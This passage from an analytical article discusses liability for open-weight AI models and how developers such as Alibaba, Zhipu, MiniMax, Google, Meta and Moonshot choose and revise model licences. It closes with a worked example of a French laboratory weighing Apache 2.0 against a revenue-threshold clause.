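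States could also legislate. In July, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a model state bill on product liability for frontier models. It defines a "substantial alteration" as a modification by someone other than the developer that materially changes the model, for example its capabilities. Such a definition would give courts a way to separate the laboratory's work from the fine-tuning firm's. Liability would depend largely on whether training on eighty billion tokens of medical text, or a tenth of that, counts as a material change.

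### Declaring a model unfit for high-risk uses

Suppose the laboratory had included a clause like Ergo's, stating that it had not designed or tested the model for high-risk uses, and the software company built its medical program anyway.

The clause would help the laboratory most against the software company, which couldn't plausibly complain that the model was unsuitable for medicine. An American jury might also assign the company a larger share of the fault for ignoring a written warning. If the laboratory had banned medical use, the company would also have broken the licence.

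If a patient sues the laboratory, the licence clause is only one piece of evidence. Under the EU directive, a court deciding whether a product is defective considers how its maker presented it, so a statement about intended use counts in the laboratory's favour. But the court also considers reasonably foreseeable use, which includes some misuse, and a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. The court would probably give the clause little weight if the laboratory had promoted the model's scores on medical exams in its announcement.

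Ergo's licence also allows consequential medical decisions under human oversight, so Amazon plainly foresaw some medical use. A clause describing the developer's tests and the failures they found would be more useful than a general statement of unfitness. The software company might have learned from such a clause that the model confuses blood thinners.

### Whether open-weight developers should be liable

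Bryan Choi, an American law professor, has made the fullest case for liability by comparing free software with charity. In *Tainted Source Code*, Choi (2025) argues that when courts decided who should pay for illness caused by spoiled food, they traditionally ignored whether the food was a gift. Legislatures later gave donors limited protection. American law, for example, shields people who donate food in good faith unless they are grossly negligent. In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi (2026) applies the same reasoning to models, arguing that a free release may benefit the public greatly but doesn't remove the ordinary reasons for requiring care.

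Another argument for holding the laboratory liable is that it can't recall the weights, so the time before release is its last good chance to find a fault. It may also be the only company in the chain with enough money to compensate many victims. If only small firms could be liable, they could go bankrupt after a serious accident, and the laboratory would have less reason to test.

Opponents reply that responsibility should fall on whoever controlled the choice that caused the harm. *Responsibility follows control*, a dri.es blog post on open-weight models, assigns responsibility for training and release to model developers, for permissions and deployment to product builders, and for deliberate misuse to users. In the patient's case, the software company decided to let the program answer without a nurse. Involving one would probably have prevented the injury, whatever the model's faults.

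*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that non-expert judges and juries would write the first safety standards, and that developers can always apply stronger safeguards to closed models than to open ones. A jury that compared the two could therefore find almost any open release careless. Laboratories might respond by keeping their weights private, which would harm universities and hospitals that need to run models themselves. Lawfare published a middle position, in which tort law fills gaps until lawmakers pass proper regulation and then supplements it.

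Openness also comes in degrees, as Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) argue in the *Wisconsin Law Review*. A court could therefore treat a laboratory that publishes its test results more leniently than one that publishes only weights, because the results let companies that use the model protect themselves.

The two sides are closer than they appear. Choi asks for due care, and the blog post accepts that developers are responsible for training and release. Both positions fit negligence, under which the laboratory would be liable if it knew that its model confused common drugs and released the model without a warning. They differ more over liability without fault, which the EU directive can impose for a commercial release even after careful testing. Such liability is reasonable for the software company, which sets the price of its program and can insure it. It is harder to justify for a laboratory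 that earns nothing from the clinic and doesn't know the program exists, but easier if the laboratory also sells access to the same model.

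## Choosing a licence for a new model

A laboratory has to choose a model's licence before it knows how many people will want the model. It can choose a different licence for the next release, as most large developers have done. Alibaba, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu have all come to use a standard licence for a smaller model and their own terms for the largest one.

### Five aims

A laboratory releasing a model usually wants adoption, some income, some control over how people use the model, terms that a customer's lawyer can approve quickly, and a good reputation among developers. No licence achieves all five. A clause that charges large hosts earns money only if those hosts offer the model, and it gives them a reason to offer a different one. A list of forbidden uses may reassure critics, but customers then have to check their plans against it.

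| Licence family | Adoption | Income | Control over use | Legal simplicity | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | Fewest obstacles | Only from services and other products | None | Lawyers know the text | Developers welcome it |
| Custom with thresholds | Small users unaffected; large hosts must negotiate | A share from large hosts that sign | Only over companies that need an agreement | Users must check definitions and revenue | Suffers if the developer calls the model open source |
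| Custom with use restrictions | Some firms choose another model | None | Firms with lawyers mostly comply | Users must interpret the list and pass it on | Shows concern about harm, but open-source advocates object |
| Non-commercial | Mainly researchers and hobbyists | Separate commercial licences | Commercial users need permission | "Commercial" is hard to define | Can cause a backlash |
| Royalty-bearing | Only companies willing to report revenue | A share of sales | Strongest, through signed contracts | A negotiation for each customer | Depends on the rate |

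### How developers changed their terms

Alibaba's first Qwen licence, in 2023, required companies with more than 100 million monthly users to apply for permission, according to Huxiu. Alibaba later moved many models to Apache 2.0 to attract developers, and in August 2026 it returned to custom terms for Qwen3.8-Max while keeping Apache 2.0 for the 27B model. eWeek sees the 27B model as a way to find customers, who start for free and eventually have to pay when they move up to Max. eWeek doesn't quote Alibaba on this, and it probably exaggerates how many customers will pay, because most businesses can use Max without a separate licence. Huxiu's explanation fits the terms better: Alibaba is happy for people to build most things with Qwen, but doesn't want them to use its best weights for a free rival to its own coding tool, Qoder.

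Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, limited its first ChatGLM model to non-commercial research. It let companies use the next two generations commercially for free if they registered, and it released its flagship models under the MIT licence from GLM-4.5 until 25 August 2026, when it released GLM-5.3 under its own licence. According to *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by the Italian technology company noze, this licence follows MIT almost word for word but adds one condition. A company that sells access to models, and whose group has revenue above $10 billion in any twelve months, must pass a Z.ai security review before using GLM-5.3 commercially. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash kept the plain MIT licence.

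Zhipu seems to have added the condition for safety rather than money. Its model page, *GLM-5.3*, says the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" during training. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu held back the weights for a safety evaluation with outside security partners. The review could make the largest cloud companies more careful about whom they serve, but it does nothing to stop an attacker who downloads a copy. Zhipu also decides what the review covers, so a cloud company can't know in advance what it would have to disclose.

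The most public dispute was over MiniMax's M2.7, released in April 2026 under what the company called a modified MIT licence, which barred commercial use without written permission. On the model's Hugging Face discussion page, users asked whether they could use their own copy to write code for a commercial program. Ryan Lee, who handles developer relations at MiniMax, answered that personal use was free and admitted that "modified MIT" had been a poor description. According to BestHub, the company then added a clause that expressly allowed personal use, including coding with a self-hosted copy.

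Lee's stated reason for the restriction had little to do with licence fees. Hosts were offering poor versions of MiniMax's models, for example ones they had compressed too much, and customers blamed MiniMax for the results. Several users replied that the company should instead protect its trademark, by letting anyone host the model but allowing only good hosts to use the name. That would solve the problem Lee described better than the licence, which required commercial users to display "Built with MiniMax M2.7" and so would put the name on the bad copies too.

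Lee also told users that some colleagues had opposed releasing the weights at all, and that a backlash would make the next release harder to argue for. Two months later MiniMax released M3 with a revenue threshold instead of a ban. Huxiu quotes a user who thanked the team for listening.

Google moved in the same direction when it released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0 on 2 April 2026. Earlier Gemma models had custom terms and a separate use policy. In its launch announcement, *Gemma 4*, the company wrote, "You gave us feedback, and we listened." In a second post with the same main title, *Gemma 4* (2026), Google explained that developers wanted autonomy, control and clarity, and that Apache's terms were well understood. It also reported that people had downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times and made over 100,000 variants. They did this under the old terms, so the custom licence can't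 have been much of an obstacle for most of them.

Sam Witteveen, a developer quoted by InfoQ (2026), was pleased that people could now use Google's best open model with "no strings attached". In the same article, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that Gemma 4's success would depend entirely on how easy it was to use.

Meta has moved both towards and away from permissive licensing this year. It gave its Llama models custom licences and kept the first Muse Spark model private in the spring. On 10 August it released the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0 (Hugging Face, 2026), which Willison (2026) called a step up from the "janky Llama licenses of old". In October, Meta published the much larger Muse Spark Open under a new Muse Model License. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes "limited commercial terms" that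 let many developers use the model for free, which implies that some can't.

Meta says it releases the weights because it wants everyone to have access to the best models. Fortune (2026) adds a commercial motive, noting that Llama gave Meta influence over other developers even while rivals earned more by selling access. Patience (2026), in the analyst's newsletter *Edition 15*, argues that open models limit what every other laboratory can charge, even if few people use them. A company that earns its money from advertising can accept that limit, but a laboratory that depends on API sales would lower its own prices by releasing an open model.

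Moonshot tightened its terms between Kimi K2 and K3. Large products only had to credit K2, but large hosts need an agreement to sell K3. Huxiu connects this change to the growth of the hosting business, since coding tools and agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots. Moonshot seems to have avoided MiniMax's mistake in describing its model. Willison (2026) noticed that Moonshot's own materials consistently call K3 "open weight" and never open source.

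Amazon's change was the most abrupt. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, an analyst firm's survey of the market, quotes Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, telling analysts in 2025, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." A year later Amazon published Ergo's weights, with a clause that requires large hosts to sign a contract.

These reversals are better evidence of what developers worry about than of which licence works best. Google and MiniMax loosened their terms after complaints, mostly from people who run models themselves. Moonshot and Alibaba tightened theirs for big hosts and direct competitors, who had less reason to complain in public and more money to negotiate with.

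### What the market figures show

RedMonk tracks 96 models and counts 51% of them as open in some fashion. This percentage is a share of the models the firm chose to follow and does not measure how much people use them. It also combines Apache releases with models whose licences have revenue clauses.

According to Mozilla figures relayed by the Open Source Initiative, open models account for 20% of usage by tokens but only 4% of revenue. Closed models, with the other 80% of tokens and 96% of revenue, therefore earn about six times as much per token. If the 4% includes sales by independent hosts, the developers of open models earn even less.

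Permissive licences let hosts sell a model without paying its developer, but they are probably not the only reason for the missing revenue, because open models are also cheaper and somewhat less capable. Mozilla puts the best open model three points behind the closed leader at 60% of the price, and calculates that the lowest price for a model of GPT-4's standard fell about sixtyfold in 45 months. Customers would probably pay less for a weaker model under any licence, and the low prices may have increased usage.

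To isolate the effect of a licence, a researcher would need to compare the same weights under two sets of terms. Falcon 40B came close in 2023, when TII replaced its royalty terms with Apache 2.0, but TII made the change within weeks of the release, while interest in the model was still growing. M2.7 and M3 are different models, and so are the two versions of GLM-5.3, Flash and a larger model. By 2 September, according to noze, people had downloaded Flash 441,348 times and the larger model 94,403 times. But Flash is less than half the size, and a clause about companies with $10 billion in revenue is unlikely to have put off many individual downloaders. The larger model's page later showed 410,074 downloads in a month.

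Mozilla's developer survey suggests that most users of open models have problems other than licensing. Of 1,411 developers, 27% named computing costs as a challenge with open models, 26% named security, privacy or compliance, and 24% named maintenance. Licence terms are not among the listed answers, perhaps because Mozilla didn't offer that option, but some of the compliance worries may be about licences. Open models also reach production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which Mozilla attributes to poor tooling.

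Custom terms haven't kept hosts away from the strongest models either. Several hosts offered K3 as soon as Moonshot released the weights, and hosts including Fireworks AI and Together AI offered Muse Spark Open at launch. When customers ask for a model by name, its developer can include a clause that hosts would reject for a weaker model. But, as Huxiu notes, hosts and developers have alternatives when an MIT-licensed model of similar quality exists.

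### Earning money from freely licensed models

On 13 August 2026 DeepSeek published a new version of V4-Pro's weights, still under the MIT licence, and announced peak and off-peak pricing for its own API. The price of output at peak times rose from 6 to 27 yuan per million tokens. The licence lets anyone host the same weights and charge less, so DeepSeek can sustain this price only if it runs the model more cheaply, faster or more reliably than others can.

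According to leaked notes of an investor meeting cited by Huxiu, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that DeepSeek set prices to recover its costs in ten months and that third parties couldn't match those costs. DeepSeek's price rise weakens that advantage. A host that spends 10 yuan to produce a million tokens would have lost money at the old price, but it can now charge 20 yuan, undercut DeepSeek at peak times and still make a profit.

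In 2025, Zhipu earned 534 million yuan, or 73.7% of its revenue, by installing models on customers' own systems, and the other 190 million yuan from its cloud API. It raised API prices by 83% in the first quarter of 2026, and usage still grew by 400%. Its platform's annualised revenue, which projects current sales over a full year, reached 1.7 billion yuan, about nine times what the API earned in 2025. Zhipu's managers told investors that a strong enough model gives its API pricing power.

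These figures show that a company can build sizeable sales around MIT-licensed weights. They don't show that the licence caused the growth, because Zhipu was also improving its models. They also measure revenue rather than profit. Installation work suits a laboratory in a country where many large customers want to run models on their own machines, but it needs engineers who can visit those customers, whom a small research team may not have.

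A laboratory can also sell access before it publishes the weights. Moonshot offered K3 only on its own platform from 16 July and released the weights on 27 July. RedMonk finds that Chinese developers typically wait 10 to 14 days to release weights, while American ones often take a hundred days or more, if they release them at all. During that period the laboratory has no competing hosts, whatever licence it chooses later. A long delay can annoy developers who were promised the weights, and the model loses much of its value if a better one comes out in the meantime.

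Some companies don't need their models to earn money directly. RedMonk's examples are NVIDIA, which sells the hardware that models run on, IBM, which sells consulting and software, and Google and Alibaba, which sell cloud services. Chinese developers also benefit from state support, including an $8 billion national investment fund. RedMonk considers start-ups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot at greater financial risk because they have no established business to pay for training.

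### The database precedent

Huxiu compares the new model licences with earlier changes by software companies. Since 2018, the database company MongoDB, the search engine company Elastic, and HashiCorp, which makes tools for managing servers, have all changed their licences because cloud companies were selling hosted versions of their open-source products without paying them.

MongoDB's 2018 licence requires anyone who sells the database as a service to publish the source code of the whole service. Elastic dropped Apache 2.0 for its search engine in 2021, and HashiCorp barred competing commercial use of new versions of its products in 2023. Users could keep using and developing the older versions under the old terms. Amazon turned the last Apache version of Elastic's software into OpenSearch, and other developers did the same with HashiCorp's Terraform, creating OpenTofu. Elastic added an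 open-source licence again in 2024.

A cloud company would find it harder to do this with a model. Programmers can improve old code bit by bit, but they can't turn K2.5 into a competitor for K3 without a lot of computing power. A laboratory is therefore in a stronger position than Elastic was, as long as its next model is clearly better.

A model developer's position is weaker than MongoDB's in two other respects. Copyright plainly covers a database's code but may not cover weights. Customers can also switch models much more easily than databases. An application that sends text to one model can often send it to another after a few days of testing, while changing databases may mean moving years of records and rewriting the code that searches them. A revenue clause is therefore riskier for a model with close permissive rivals than it was for MongoDB.

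Huxiu also likens the clauses to the licence for Unreal Engine, a tool for making video games, which is free until a game's revenue passes a threshold and then costs a share of the sales. A studio can calculate that cost before it starts because the Unreal licence gives the rate, whereas K3's licence does not.

### Making the choice

The table starts from the laboratory's position, because the same licence can be sensible for one company and expensive for another.

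| The laboratory's position | Licence to consider first | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| It sells hardware, cloud services or consulting | Apache 2.0 or OpenMDW | Income from the weights themselves |
| Its model has close rivals under permissive licences | Apache 2.0 or MIT | Very little, since users could switch |
| It can run the model more cheaply than other hosts | MIT or Apache 2.0, with a paid API | Protection if other hosts catch up |
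| Large clouds need its model because customers ask for it | A threshold for hosts, with a clear exemption for internal use | Open-source status, the EU exemption and possibly some hosts |
| It wants a fee from every business that uses the model | Non-commercial terms with a priced commercial licence | Most business users |
| It fears that the model could cause serious harm | None until it has removed the ability or decided to keep the weights private | Some performance, or the release |

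Suppose a laboratory in Lyon with 90 employees has trained a model that reads contracts and technical documents. The laboratory earns €12 million a year, €9 million from installing models for customers and €3 million from its API. Two models of similar quality are already available, one under Apache 2.0 and one under MIT. The laboratory used too little computing power in training for the AI Act's presumption of systemic risk to apply.

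The first option is a clause like K3's. The laboratory estimates that large hosts would sell €4 million of access to the model each year. A 30% share would be €1.2 million, provided that every host signs, reports its sales accurately and doesn't offer one of the two rivals instead. An average installation contract is worth €300,000, so losing four contracts a year would cancel the gain. The laboratory could lose them if fewer engineers try the model on a cloud platform and recommend it to their employers.

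Consulting firms are a bigger threat to the laboratory, because they could install the model for the same customers at a lower price. If they took a fifth of its installation business, the laboratory would lose €1.8 million a year. K3's clause wouldn't prevent this, because a firm that sets up a model on a bank's own servers is probably not selling access to it. A non-commercial licence would prevent it, but the bank would then be likely to choose a rival model, which the consulting firm would install instead.

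Apache 2.0 is therefore the better choice for this model. It includes a patent licence that a bank's lawyers will recognise, and the model could qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemption. The laboratory can choose to offer the model only through its own API for the first two weeks. It should also register the model's name as a trademark and publish the quality standards that a host must meet to use the name, as MiniMax's users proposed. Apache 2.0 allows this because it does not license trademarks.

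A developer that wants customers to choose it over a cheaper consulting firm has to offer something that isn't in the download. Early access to the next version, a guarantee that covers errors, and staff who know how the model was trained would all be hard for a competitor to copy.

A threshold clause could be worth the effort of negotiating next year if the laboratory trains a larger model that leads its field and expects large hosts to sell €40 million of access to it. A 30% share would be €12 million, as much as the laboratory's whole income today, and the hosts would have no close substitute. The laboratory should then define "affiliate" and the revenue period, state its rate, exempt internal use and avoid calling the result a modified MIT licence. The contract-reading model would stay under Apache 2.0.
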